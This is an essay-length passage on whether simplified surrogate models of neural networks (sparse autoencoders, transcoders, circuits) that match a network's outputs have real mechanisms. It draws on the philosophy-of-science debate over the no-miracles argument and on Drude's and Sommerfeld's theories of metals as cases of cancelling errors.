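# When a simplified model predicts a neural network correctly, are its internal mechanisms real?

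## What a simplified model of a network is, and what it can match

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by describing the computations inside it. The networks are too large to read directly, so researchers often build a surrogate model, a simpler model that reproduces the behaviour of a network or one of its parts. They study how the surrogate works and conclude that the network works the same way. Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar inference, from a theory's successful predictions to its truth. Judging the inference from surrogate to network requires knowing what surrogates are and what researchers have checked when they report that a surrogate agrees with its network.

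### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training sets the network's weights. The numbers the network computes for a given input are called its activations.

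A layer has two sublayers. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately: it maps the vector onto a larger set of hidden units, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back. Both sublayers add their output to the vector that came in; neither overwrites it. So, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain, the vector at any depth is a sum of everything that earlier sublayers contributed. With $h_0$ for a token's starting vector, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

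$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k\right).$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because each contribution is added to the total, they can replace a single MLP's output with something else and run the rest of the network.

### Why researchers look for features

Single neurons seem like the natural units to study, and researchers started with them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the observations that led researchers to move away from neurons: one neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, the way a network represents a concept seems to change between layers, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons.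 If that is right, the better unit is a feature, a variable that researchers take the network to represent internally, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. Under the definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a feature's activation must predict a concept and also matter causally to that concept's presence or expression.

The case against using neurons as units of explanation is weaker than it was. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap studied neurons' effects on the output and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. But even if each neuron is readable, there can be too many to follow.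 inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted how many neurons a model must keep on each token to hold the rise in its prediction loss to 2.9%. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Nobody can follow 286,000 units through one token, so some simplification is still needed, whichever unit one prefers.

### Sparse autoencoders

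A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. Take an activation vector $h$. An encoder turns it into a longer list of coefficients $z$, one per feature, nearly all of them zero. A decoder multiplies each coefficient by that feature's fixed direction and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training adjusts both halves to minimise, on average over a large body of text,

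$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its price.

Designers usually hold every feature's direction at unit length. Without that constraint, as Barez and colleagues explain, an SAE can lower the penalty by shrinking all its coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate. The reconstruction stays the same, and the SAE is no sparser than before.

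The constraint closes that loophole, but the objective still has no term for how the network computed $h$ or what later layers do with it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes the reconstruction and sparsity that the objective rewards from recovery of the structure behind the activations. It cites an experiment on synthetic data generated from 128 known features, which makes it possible to count how many an SAE finds. A variant that keeps a fixed number of coefficients per input recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 coefficients, and 23.4% when it kept 50. Allowing more coefficients cannot worsen the best achievable reconstruction, so a low reconstruction error would not have revealed that the second setting missed most of the features.

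### Transcoders, replacement models and circuits

An SAE describes a network's state by taking in a vector and outputting approximately the same vector, but it doesn't show how the network computed that state. A transcoder also has sparse features, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it imitates a computation. The layer is usually the MLP sublayer. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders with an SAE's objective, except that the error term compares the prediction with the MLP's real output. In a blind test on 50 features of each kind, they could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

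Transcoders are useful because they let us describe how two features connect in general, across all inputs. The direct contribution of an early transcoder feature to a later one is the early feature's activation on the given input multiplied by a fixed connection strength, which depends only on the transcoders' weights. This description holds for the transcoders, but it may not hold for the MLPs they replace.

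A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a transcoder whose features may write to all later layers as well as their own. The predicted MLP output at layer 10, say, is a sum of contributions from features at layers 1 to 10. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. (Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved its main effort from full decomposition towards nearer-term safety work, according to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*.)

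Replacing the MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions gives a replacement model, a network with surrogates for some of the original components. Researchers can run and study it instead of the original. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes easy cases.

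Half is not much if the aim is to explain the network, so Ameisen and colleagues also build a "local" replacement model for a single prompt. It keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run and adds back the CLT's error at every layer. These corrections make its activations and outputs match the original's exactly on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues say explicitly that this match doesn't guarantee that the mechanisms are the same.

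A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections thought to carry out a given behaviour. Its nodes can be attention heads, whole MLPs, features or single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. To run a circuit by itself, researchers ablate everything outside it, either removing each component's contribution or replacing it with a neutral value. In a verb agreement example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) give the network "The book on the table" but hold every connection outside the circuit at the value it has for "The books on the table". If the probability still moves from plural to singular verbs, the circuit has reproduced the behaviour.

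### One sorted list, two ways of getting there

Two sorting programs show how little equal output can settle. Give both the list 4, 2, 3, 1.

Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. The list 4, 2, 3, 1 becomes 2, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 1, then 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort first sorts the two halves separately, which gives 2, 4 and 1, 3. It then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers, which also gives 1, 2, 3, 4. The two programs return the same output for every list of numbers, so testing them on inputs and outputs can't tell them apart.

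Looking inside does. Halfway through, merge sort holds 2, 4, 1, 3, an arrangement that insertion sort never passes through on this input.

We can also tell the two programs apart by pausing each one just before its last step and changing the 2 to a 9. Insertion sort then holds 9, 3, 4 and still has to place the 1. It moves the 1 past every larger number and returns 1, 9, 3, 4. Merge sort holds two lists, 9, 4 and 1, 3, and merges them into 1, 3, 9, 4.

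A simplified model can match a network in its final outputs, its internal states, or its responses to intervention, and matching one doesn't guarantee matching the others. Commonly used scores differ in which of these they measure.

### What the usual scores measure

Most scores measure outputs. For circuits, Wu and colleagues measure how much an output quantity (in the verb example, the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural ones) shifts between two inputs, then divide the circuit's shift by the full network's. The best value is 1, and the distance from 1 is the circuit error. If the network's quantity moves from −0.6 to 0.6 and the circuit's from −0.6 to 0.48, the ratio is 1.08 / 1.2 = 0.9, and the circuit error is 0.1. The method uses ablation to construct the circuit but then compares only outputs, so the score doesn't test how the network responds to intervention. The score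 also depends on how one ablates. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-seeming changes in method often lead to significantly different scores.

KL divergence compares the network's whole probability distribution over next tokens with the surrogate's. If the network gives token $t$ the probability $P(t)$ and the surrogate gives it $Q(t)$, the divergence is $\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Matching the whole distribution is a stricter test than matching the top token, but it still covers only outputs.

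Loss after substitution is a looser test. Researchers measure how well the network predicts real text, replace the original part with the surrogate, and measure again. They often report the result as the share of loss recovered, on a scale where 0 is the loss with the part ablated and 1 is the loss of the intact network. This test compares predictions with the text rather than with the original network's predictions, so two models can have the same average loss and make different mistakes.

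An explanation of a network should account for its mistakes as much as its successes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores circuits by whether they match the network's choice, right or wrong, and separately reports how often they match its mistakes. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) makes a related distinction, with one score for how much of the network's task performance a circuit recovers and another for how closely the circuit's behaviour resembles the network's.

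Reconstruction error measures how closely a surrogate matches the network's internal states. It is the squared-distance term in the SAE's objective, and researchers often divide it by the total variance of the activations to get the fraction left unexplained. For a transcoder, it measures the match to the MLP's output. That output is an internal state of the whole network, and matching it constrains the surrogate far more than matching the final token does. But the transcoder may compute the same output in a different way from the MLP, as researchers have shown with constructed examples. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limitation, since a CLT with zero error on its training data could still have learned a different function and go wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

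Researchers have no equally settled score for how well a surrogate matches a network's responses to intervention. They generally make the same change in both and check whether the same effects follow. Ameisen and colleagues strengthen or suppress a feature and compare the effects on other features and on the output. Others use interchange interventions, which replace an internal activation with the one the network produces on another input.

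### The trouble with "faithfulness"

Papers call nearly all of these things "faithfulness". *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses the word for replicating the model's behaviour, and scores it so that lower is better. For Wu and colleagues it is the ratio whose best value is 1. Dunefsky and colleagues apply it both to a transcoder's reconstruction error and to the loss after substitution. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often call a circuit faithful when it is causally necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Calling a circuit "highly faithful" usually means that its outputs agree with the network's, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the network works as the circuit does. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out that a faithful circuit need not be complete, so it may leave out components that the network uses.

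Output match is agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the network's on a stated set of inputs. Mechanistic faithfulness, a term from *Circuit Tracing*, means that the surrogate reaches its outputs by the same intermediate steps as the network. Insertion sort has perfect output match with merge sort on all lists of numbers but almost no mechanistic faithfulness to it, because it sorts them by different steps.

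We can find out which steps a sorting program carries out by reading its code. A language model has no readable code, which is why people build surrogates for it. The evidence must therefore come from matches between the surrogate and the network, in their outputs, internal states or responses to intervention. Which of these matches justifies the claim that the network itself contains the surrogate's features and carries out its steps?

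## The argument from predictive success to truth

The simplest answer is that a close match between the surrogate's outputs and the network's is enough to show that the surrogate's mechanisms are real. One might think that a surrogate that worked quite differently from the network would not keep getting the network's outputs right. Scientific realists reason the same way about theories. They believe that our best theories are at least approximately true, even about things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons, because a false theory would be unlikely to predict so well. Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument and have disputed it for decades.

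### Success and its best explanation

*Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025) traces the argument to J. J. C. Smart and Hilary Putnam. Smart wrote in 1963 that if there really are electrons, we should expect galvanometers and cloud chambers to behave as they do. Without electrons, we would have to put that behaviour down to a "cosmic coincidence". Putnam wrote in 1975 that every philosophy except realism makes the success of science a miracle.

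These remarks are not yet an argument with premises. Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, supplies them by treating the argument as an inference to the best explanation. For a theory T, his version runs roughly as follows:

1. It is reasonable to believe the best available explanation of any fact.
2. All of T's predictions about observable phenomena are true.
3. The truth of T would explain this.
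4. No available rival explains it as well.
5. So it is reasonable to believe that T is true.

Musgrave's version concludes only that it is reasonable to believe that T is true. Philosophers more often conclude that T is true, or probably true, but that follows only if the best available explanation of a fact is always true (or probably true), and it plainly isn't. Musgrave takes an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching in the wall and little feet at midnight, finds cheese missing, and infers that there is a mouse. Even if there is no mouse, the belief was reasonable until the person found that out. So Musgrave's version of the argument is valid, but its conclusion is tentative.

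Most of the dispute is about premise 4, where it matters whether we call the alternative to truth a coincidence, as Smart does, or a miracle, as Putnam does. Pizzochero points out that a coincidence is an explanation, while a miracle is the lack of one. In van Fraassen's earlier example, two friends meet by chance at the market, and their separate reasons for being there together explain the meeting. Truth is therefore the only explanation available if the alternative is a miracle, but if the alternative is a coincidence, we have to ask how likely the coincidence was. Pizzochero argues that such a coincidence occurred in physics, when Drude's theory of metals made a correct prediction because its large errors cancelled.

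### Successful theories that were false

The best-known objection comes from the history of science. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, lists a dozen theories that were successful in their day but whose central terms, as far as we can now tell, referred to nothing. The list includes the theories of the crystalline spheres in ancient astronomy, phlogiston, caloric (the supposed fluid of heat) and the optical aether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled.

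The aether is an awkward case for realists because its success was so striking. Fresnel's theory of light implied that the shadow of a circular disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Experimenters confirmed this surprising prediction.

Laudan also finds that a theory can be right about what exists and still predict poorly. The atomic theory of eighteenth-century chemistry, for example, performed so badly that most chemists gave it up.

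Many philosophers use Laudan's list to argue by induction that because most successful theories of the past were false, today's successful theories probably are too. Some realists reply that they meant only the mature sciences. Laudan answers that they tend to define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones as limiting cases, which makes it true by definition that theories in a mature science are preserved.

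Musgrave's reply is more useful. The theories Laudan lists all eventually failed some test, so premise 2 was never true of them, and no sensible realist explains the success of a refuted theory by its truth. A realist can instead explain a theory's partial success by its partial truth. For example, the outer planets, seen from Earth, periodically reverse direction. Copernicus explained this by the Earth overtaking them as it orbits the Sun. Ptolemy kept the Earth still and gave each outer planet an extra circular motion, an epicycle, with a period of one year. The epicycles don't exist, but their period is that of the Earth's orbit, and Ptolemy had the relative motions of Earth, Sun and planets right. This true part of his theory explains why its predictions succeeded.

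Musgrave raises the worry that total success may be rare or even non-existent. If so, realists are nearly always arguing from partial success to partial truth, and they need to know which part of a theory is true. We know this for Ptolemy's theory because we have Copernicus's, and Musgrave accepts that it typically takes a successor theory to show where the old one held. *Small-r realism* (2026) similarly objects that the phrase "approximately true" doesn't indicate where a theory fails. Selective realists hope to identify the true part as whatever produced the success.

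The word "available" in premise 4 also raises a problem. According to the thesis of underdetermination, every theory has rivals that agree with it about everything observable and disagree about the rest, so no observation can favour one over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* covers the main answers. New instruments and techniques change what counts as data, so rivals that are equivalent today may not stay equivalent. And one theory may explain the data better than another that fits them equally well. Van Fraassen replies to this last answer that the winner may be "the best of a bad lot", since even a correct ranking of the available theories won't identify the true one if it is not among them.

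### Explaining success without truth

Other critics accept that science succeeds but explain its success without appealing to truth. Van Fraassen compares theories to organisms under natural selection. He argues that the surviving theories are successful because scientists discard the ones that fail, so we don't need truth to explain their success. Jarrett Leplin, whose answer Pizzochero quotes, objected that selection explains how we come to have successful theories but not what makes each theory successful. Similarly, an entrance exam in algebra explains why everyone in a class can do algebra, but not how any one student does it.

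Leplin also described and later criticised a position he called surrealism, short for "surrogate realism" (unrelated to surrogate models). The surrealist supposes only that the world behaves as if the theory were true. Musgrave thinks this explains nothing. It is like explaining why the streets are wet by saying that everything looks as it would after rain, rather than saying that it rained.

In *An Antirealist Explanation of the Success of Science*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford (2000) suggests that a theory succeeds because its predictions are close to those of the true theory, whatever that may be. Ptolemy's predictions, for instance, were close to those of Copernicus. Stanford sees no reason to prefer truth to this "predictive similarity" as an explanation of a theory's success, even when the predictions are novel.

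Stathis Psillos argued in *Predictive Similarity and the Success of Science* (2001) that Stanford's proposal does not satisfactorily explain success, and Musgrave agrees. Musgrave says we understand why Ptolemy succeeded because we can see that a one-year epicycle plays the same role as a one-year orbit. Without such details, saying that some true theory makes the same predictions just repeats that the predictions are true. This seems right for physics, where we usually have no separate reason to expect a false theory to match the predictions of an unknown true one. If we had such a reason, Stanford's explanation would be much better.

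### How common are true theories?

Colin Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, restates an objection he first raised in 2000. He takes the argument to be about probabilities. Let $T$ mean that a theory is approximately true and $S$ that it is successful. Realists say that $P(S \mid T)$ is high and $P(S \mid \neg T)$ is low, and conclude that $P(T \mid S)$ is high. But Bayes' rule gives

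$$P(T \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(S \mid T)\,P(T) + P(S \mid \neg T)\,(1 - P(T))},$$

and the realists have left out $P(T)$, the base rate of true theories among the candidates. Neglecting it is the base-rate fallacy.

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, illustrate the mistake with a medical test. One person in 1,000 has a disease. The test detects every case but is also positive for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 test positive and only one of them is ill, so a positive result means about a 2% chance of disease, though many people would say 95%.

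The false-positive rate matters as much as the base rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate theories are true and that true theories always succeed. If 20% of the 900 false theories also succeed, that adds 180 successes, and the chance that a successful theory is true is 100/280, or about 0.36. If only 1% of the false theories succeed, that adds 9, and the chance is 100/109, or about 0.92.

Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone can supply the base rate of true theories for science as a whole. Realists who could tell independently how many of our theories are true wouldn't need the no-miracles argument, and those who just assume that a good share are true have assumed what the argument was meant to prove. Counting successes among the theories that mature sciences now accept doesn't help either, because scientists chose those theories partly for their success.

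*The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) replies that realists were only ever defending a restricted group of well-established theories, so the base rate among theories in general is irrelevant. But the restricted group also has a base rate. In *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, Dyck (2023) similarly objects that several proposals of this kind replace one unknown base rate with another. Musgrave's version of the no-miracles argument contains no probabilities, so it avoids this form of the problem. Magnus and Callender think that such versions convince only people who already trust inference to the best explanation.

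*The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy* (Dawid and Hartmann, 2017) offers a more promising reply. As Dyck explains it, their argument doesn't need a value for $P(T)$ if they know $P(S)$, the share of all candidate theories that succeed. False theories make up at most $P(S \mid \neg T)/P(S)$ of the successes. So if theories in general succeed more than twice as often as false ones do, a successful theory is more likely true than not. But $P(S)$ is hard to get. Dyck points out that it has to cover every theory that scientists selected for testing, including those that failed, and nobody has a list of them.

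### The same argument about a surrogate

Put a surrogate in place of the theory, and the argument becomes:

1. It is reasonable to believe the best available explanation of any fact.
2. The surrogate's outputs match the network's.
3. The surrogate's mechanistic faithfulness would explain the match.
4. No available rival explains it as well.
5. So it is reasonable to believe that the surrogate is mechanistically faithful.

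Premise 1 is no better or worse here than elsewhere. Premise 2 is often only partly true. For instance, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement model matched the original's top token on half of the test prompts. By Musgrave's reasoning, that supports at most the conclusion that the replacement model is partly true, and we would still have to find out which part. Their local replacement models match the original exactly, but correction terms guarantee this match, so we don't need mechanistic faithfulness to explain it.

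Premise 3 is safe if the surrogate's steps are exactly the network's, but less safe if they are only nearly the same. Laudan complained that nobody had shown why approximately true theories should predict well, and the complaint applies here. A surrogate with the right features and slightly wrong connection strengths might produce outputs far from the network's after many layers. So a poor match doesn't prove that the features are wrong, just as the failures of early atomic chemistry didn't prove that there are no atoms.

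Premise 4 is much weaker for surrogates than for theories, partly because researchers train surrogates to match the network. Van Fraassen's story about selection was an analogy when he applied it to science, but it is close to a literal description of training, which repeatedly adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the mismatch. Leplin could still ask why this particular surrogate matches, but the answer need not involve the network's steps. For example, merge sort returns the same sorted lists as insertion sort, but it does so because merging two sorted halves gives a sorted whole, and that explanation doesn't involve insertion sort's steps.

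Stanford's explanation is also stronger when applied to a surrogate. Musgrave could dismiss predictive similarity as a restatement of success because we had no separate reason to expect it. Training gives us that reason, because it moves the surrogate's predictions towards those of the network, which is itself the true account of the computation. Testing the surrogate on text outside its training data rules out plain memorisation, but a surrogate whose mechanism differs from the network's could also pass that test.

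Fatollahi (2023), in *Akaike and the No Miracle Argument for Scientific Realism*, argues that even the most impressive predictive success supports only the claim that a theory's predictions are close to the truth in KL divergence, a measure also commonly used to score surrogates. The paper is about scientific theories and doesn't discuss neural networks, but its examples carry over easily. The curves $y = x$ and $y = \sin x$ nearly coincide around zero and separate further out, so a close match on the tested range is weak evidence of a close match outside it. In another example, the true curve is the sum of two waves, each with its own cause. Over a limited range, a polynomial can fit the sum as closely as we like, but nobody could tell from the polynomial that there were two causes. Similarly, a surrogate might reproduce an output that two mechanisms contribute to without containing either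 mechanism.

Realists can answer that such closeness needs explaining, and that the truth of the theory's basic ideas explains it. Fatollahi responds that scientific method is enough to explain it. Scientists keep replacing theories with ones that fit the data better or are simpler, and this brings their predictions closer to the truth whether or not the basic ideas are right. The corresponding explanation for a surrogate is shorter, since its training rewards closeness to the network.

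The argument's other weakness is that rival models are easy to produce. Philosophers disagree about whether serious physical theories have rivals that fit all possible observations equally well, but a researcher studying a neural network can produce candidate rivals by changing the size of the feature dictionary, the sparsity penalty or the random starting weights and retraining the surrogate. If several surrogates match the network equally well but give conflicting accounts of its internal steps, at most one is entirely right, and the researcher can't tell which from their outputs alone.

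Both weaknesses show up in Bayes' rule. More rivals mean a lower prior for each one, and training makes wrong surrogates more likely to match. If the prior is 0.1, as in the earlier example, but training gets 90% of wrong surrogates to match, the posterior is 100/910, or about 0.11, which is barely higher than the prior.

In other respects someone studying a network is much better off than a physicist. Anyone who can run a network with access to its weights can record every activation, change any of them and observe the downstream effects, whereas nobody can record the state of every electron in a wire. Surrogates with the same outputs may predict different internal states or different effects of an intervention, and we used such differences to tell the two sorting programs apart. Examining a network's internals can therefore resolve some of the underdetermination. It may not resolve all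 of it, because researchers still have to interpret the activations they record, and a feature is one such interpretation.

Researchers can also construct networks whose mechanism they know in advance. Magnus and Callender observe that doctors can check a test for a disease because infected people eventually develop symptoms, while true theories never show any further sign of being true. The known mechanism of a constructed network provides such a check. Researchers can train many surrogates on the network and measure how often those that use the wrong steps still match it, which gives an estimate of $P(S \mid \neg T)$. If they also record the surrogates that fail to match, they can calculate the overall success rate, which Dawid and Hartmann need and historians of science can't recover. If 60% of all surrogates match, and wrong ones match 20% of the time, then at least two in three of the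 matching surrogates are right.

This is unnecessary for the constructed network itself, since its makers already know how it works, but researchers can apply the rates to networks that nobody understands yet. Magnus and Callender describe physicists doing something similar with the W particle. Other events could have mimicked its signature, but the physicists could use independently tested theories of those events to work out how often that would happen. Magnus and Callender call this a "retail" argument, meaning one about a particular kind of thing, and they think most of the debates worth having are retail ones.

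A claim about a language model's features would then depend on how often wrong surrogates of that type pass that test. This rate has to be estimated from networks with known mechanisms, and the estimate will be too low if wrong surrogates can match a language model more easily than they can match those networks.

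## Two theories in physics that succeeded although they were false

Nobody knows how often false theories succeed, but physicists can sometimes work out exactly how one did. In 1900 Paul Drude explained a puzzling regularity in metals with a theory that was wrong about how fast electrons move, how much heat they absorb and what they collide with. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld derived an exact formula for the energy levels of hydrogen from electron orbits that don't exist. Better theories later gave nearly the same result as Drude's and exactly the same result as Sommerfeld's, so we can compare each false derivation with the better one step by step. Many physicists have concluded that both men were lucky and their errors cancelled.

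### The regularity Drude explained

A metal's electrical conductivity, $\sigma$, measures how much current flows for a given electric field. Its thermal conductivity, $\kappa$, measures how much heat flows for a given temperature gradient. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz found that the ratio of the two is about the same for different metals at the same temperature. Some twenty years later Ludvig Lorenz found that the ratio rises in proportion to the absolute temperature $T$. So the quantity

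$$L = \frac{\kappa}{\sigma T},$$

which physicists call the Lorenz number, hardly depends on the metal or the temperature. A typical value is $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$ W Ω/K². Among the metals that Pizzochero compares at 273 K, sodium has the lowest value, $2.12 \times 10^{-8}$, and niobium the highest, $2.90 \times 10^{-8}$.

Drude was the first to explain this, three years after the discovery of the electron, by applying the theory of gases to metals. He pictured the electrons as classical particles that move freely until they hit one of the metal's fixed ions and bounce off in a random direction. Let $\tau$ be the average time between collisions, $n$ the number of electrons per unit volume, and $e$ and $m$ an electron's charge and mass.

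An electric field speeds an electron up between collisions, and each collision wipes out what it gained. On average this leaves a slow drift, proportional to $\tau$, and the conductivity is

$$\sigma = \frac{n e^2 \tau}{m}.$$

Heat flows because electrons arriving from the hot side carry more energy than those arriving from the cold side. The theory of gases gives

$$\kappa = \tfrac{1}{3}\, v^2 \tau\, c_V,$$

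where $v^2$ is the electrons' mean squared speed and $c_V$ is their heat capacity, the energy it takes to warm the electrons in a unit volume by one degree. If we divide one conductivity by the other, $\tau$ cancels:

$$L = \frac{m\, v^2 c_V}{3 n e^2 T}.$$

This cancellation matters because Drude couldn't calculate $\tau$. As Simon (2014) explains in an Oxford lecture, a theory with an unknown $\tau$ would fit almost any measured conductivity, so the ratio is a much better test than the formula for $\sigma$ alone.

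Drude then needed values for $v^2$ and $c_V$, and he took them from classical physics. In a classical gas the average kinetic energy of a particle is $\tfrac{3}{2}kT$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. So $v^2 = 3kT/m$ and $c_V = \tfrac{3}{2}nk$, and

$$L = \frac{3}{2}\left(\frac{k}{e}\right)^2 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{W Ω/K}^2.$$

The result is a little under half the measured value and is the same for every metal at every temperature. Drude hadn't used the measured ratio to build his theory.

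### A slip that improved the fit

Drude's own paper gave a better number, about $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$, because he made a mistake. Singh (2024), in *Drude's lesser known error of a factor of two and Lorentz's correction*, traces it to a confusion between two average times. Drude's electrical conductivity depends on $\tau_a$, the average time since an electron's last collision, taken over all the electrons at one instant. For the heat flow, he used an existing formula that contains the distance an electron travels between collisions. He calculated that distance using $2\tau_a$, as if an electron had, on average, as far to go before its next collision as it had travelled since its last. Singh shows that deriving the heat flow from the same average over electrons at one instant gives $\tau_a$ instead, so Drude's thermal conductivity was twice as large as it should have been relative to his electrical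 conductivity.

Hendrik Lorentz corrected the mistake in 1905 by using the same time for both currents. The predicted Lorenz number dropped from 7% below the typical measured value to less than half that value.

Pizzochero mentions the error in a footnote and says that it has no scientific or philosophical significance. That seems hasty. The close agreement that Drude reported came partly from this error in his derivation. Lorentz's correction made the theory more consistent but less accurate, so anyone who judged it only by its fit to the data would have rejected it.

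### Two errors of about a hundredfold

According to the textbooks that Pizzochero quotes, physicists long took the success with the Lorenz number as strong evidence for Drude's picture of electrons. The picture is wrong. Electrons in a metal are not classical particles, since their quantum wavelength is about as large as the distance between atoms. They also scatter off vibrations and impurities rather than bouncing off the ions one by one.

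A realist could point out that Drude was at least right that metals contain electrons. Pizzochero answers that a claim can refer to something real and still be false, as in "Michele Pizzochero is ten metres tall."

In 1928 Sommerfeld replaced Drude's classical gas with a quantum one. At most two electrons can occupy the same quantum state, so the electrons in a metal fill the available states from the lowest energy upwards. The highest filled energy, the Fermi energy $\varepsilon_F$, is a few electronvolts, while the thermal energy $kT$ at room temperature is only about 0.025 electronvolts. This has two consequences:

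- The electrons at the top, which do the conducting, move much faster than particles in a classical gas, with $v^2 = 2\varepsilon_F/m$.
- Most electrons can't absorb heat, because the states just above them are already full. Only those within roughly $kT$ of the top can, so the heat capacity is much smaller than Drude's: $c_V = \frac{\pi^2}{2}\frac{kT}{\varepsilon_F}\,nk$.

Putting these into the same expression for $L$ gives

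$$L = \frac{\pi^2}{3}\left(\frac{k}{e}\right)^2 = 2.44 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{W Ω/K}^2,$$

which agrees very well with measurement.

In a metal with a Fermi energy of 5 electronvolts at room temperature, $\varepsilon_F$ is 200 times $kT$, so Drude's $v^2$ is about 133 times too small and his $c_V$ is about 61 times too large. Pizzochero rounds both factors to 100. (The paper's closing summary swaps the directions of the two errors, but its derivation gives them as stated here.) The Lorenz number depends on the product of $v^2$ and $c_V$, so the two errors mostly cancel.

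Pizzochero tests this by imagining two hybrid theories, each of which corrects one of Drude's errors and keeps the other. The table gives the Lorenz number for all four combinations, all for the same metal.

| $v^2$ from | $c_V$ from | Formula for $L$ | $L$ in W Ω/K² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drude | Drude | $\frac{3}{2}(k/e)^2$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Sommerfeld | Drude | $\frac{\varepsilon_F}{kT}(k/e)^2$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
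| Drude | Sommerfeld | $\frac{\pi^2}{2}\frac{kT}{\varepsilon_F}(k/e)^2$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Sommerfeld | Sommerfeld | $\frac{\pi^2}{3}(k/e)^2$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$ |

Each hybrid contains more truth than Drude's theory, yet one overestimates the Lorenz number and the other underestimates it, by a factor of around a hundred. Neither hybrid reproduces the regularity that Drude set out to explain, because its Lorenz number varies with the temperature and the metal. Pizzochero concludes that making a false theory truer need not make it more successful.

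Improving both parts can make the total less accurate. Pizzochero gives an example from density-functional theory, a standard method for calculating the properties of materials. A crude approximation usually overestimates one contribution to the energy of a metal's surface and underestimates another, and the errors cancel to give an accurate total. A more refined approximation improves both contributions, but their errors cancel less completely, so the total is less accurate. For instance, if the errors are +10 and −10, reducing them to +6 and −2 changes the total error from 0 to +4.

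### A measurement that exposes one of the errors

Pizzochero's hybrids take the true values from Sommerfeld's theory. But we can also detect that two errors cancel without a better theory, by finding a quantity that depends on only one of them.

The thermopower of a metal is such a quantity. When one end of a metal bar is hotter than the other, the electrons at the hot end move faster, so there is a net drift towards the cold end. Charge builds up there until its electric field stops the drift. The thermopower $Q$ is the strength of this field divided by the temperature gradient. Toffoli (2026), in *The Drude Theory of Metals*, derives it by setting the two drifts equal and opposite. Once again $\tau$ cancels, and the result is

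$$Q = -\frac{1}{3e}\,\frac{d}{dT}\!\left(\frac{m v^2}{2}\right) = -\frac{c_V}{3 n e}.$$

The electrons' speed affects the thermopower only through how much their kinetic energy changes with temperature, which is the heat capacity $c_V$. So nothing else in the formula can offset an error in $c_V$. Drude's heat capacity gives a thermopower of −43 microvolts per degree, but measured values are on the order of one microvolt per degree. With Sommerfeld's heat capacity, the same formula gives about −0.7 microvolts per degree for the metal in the table.

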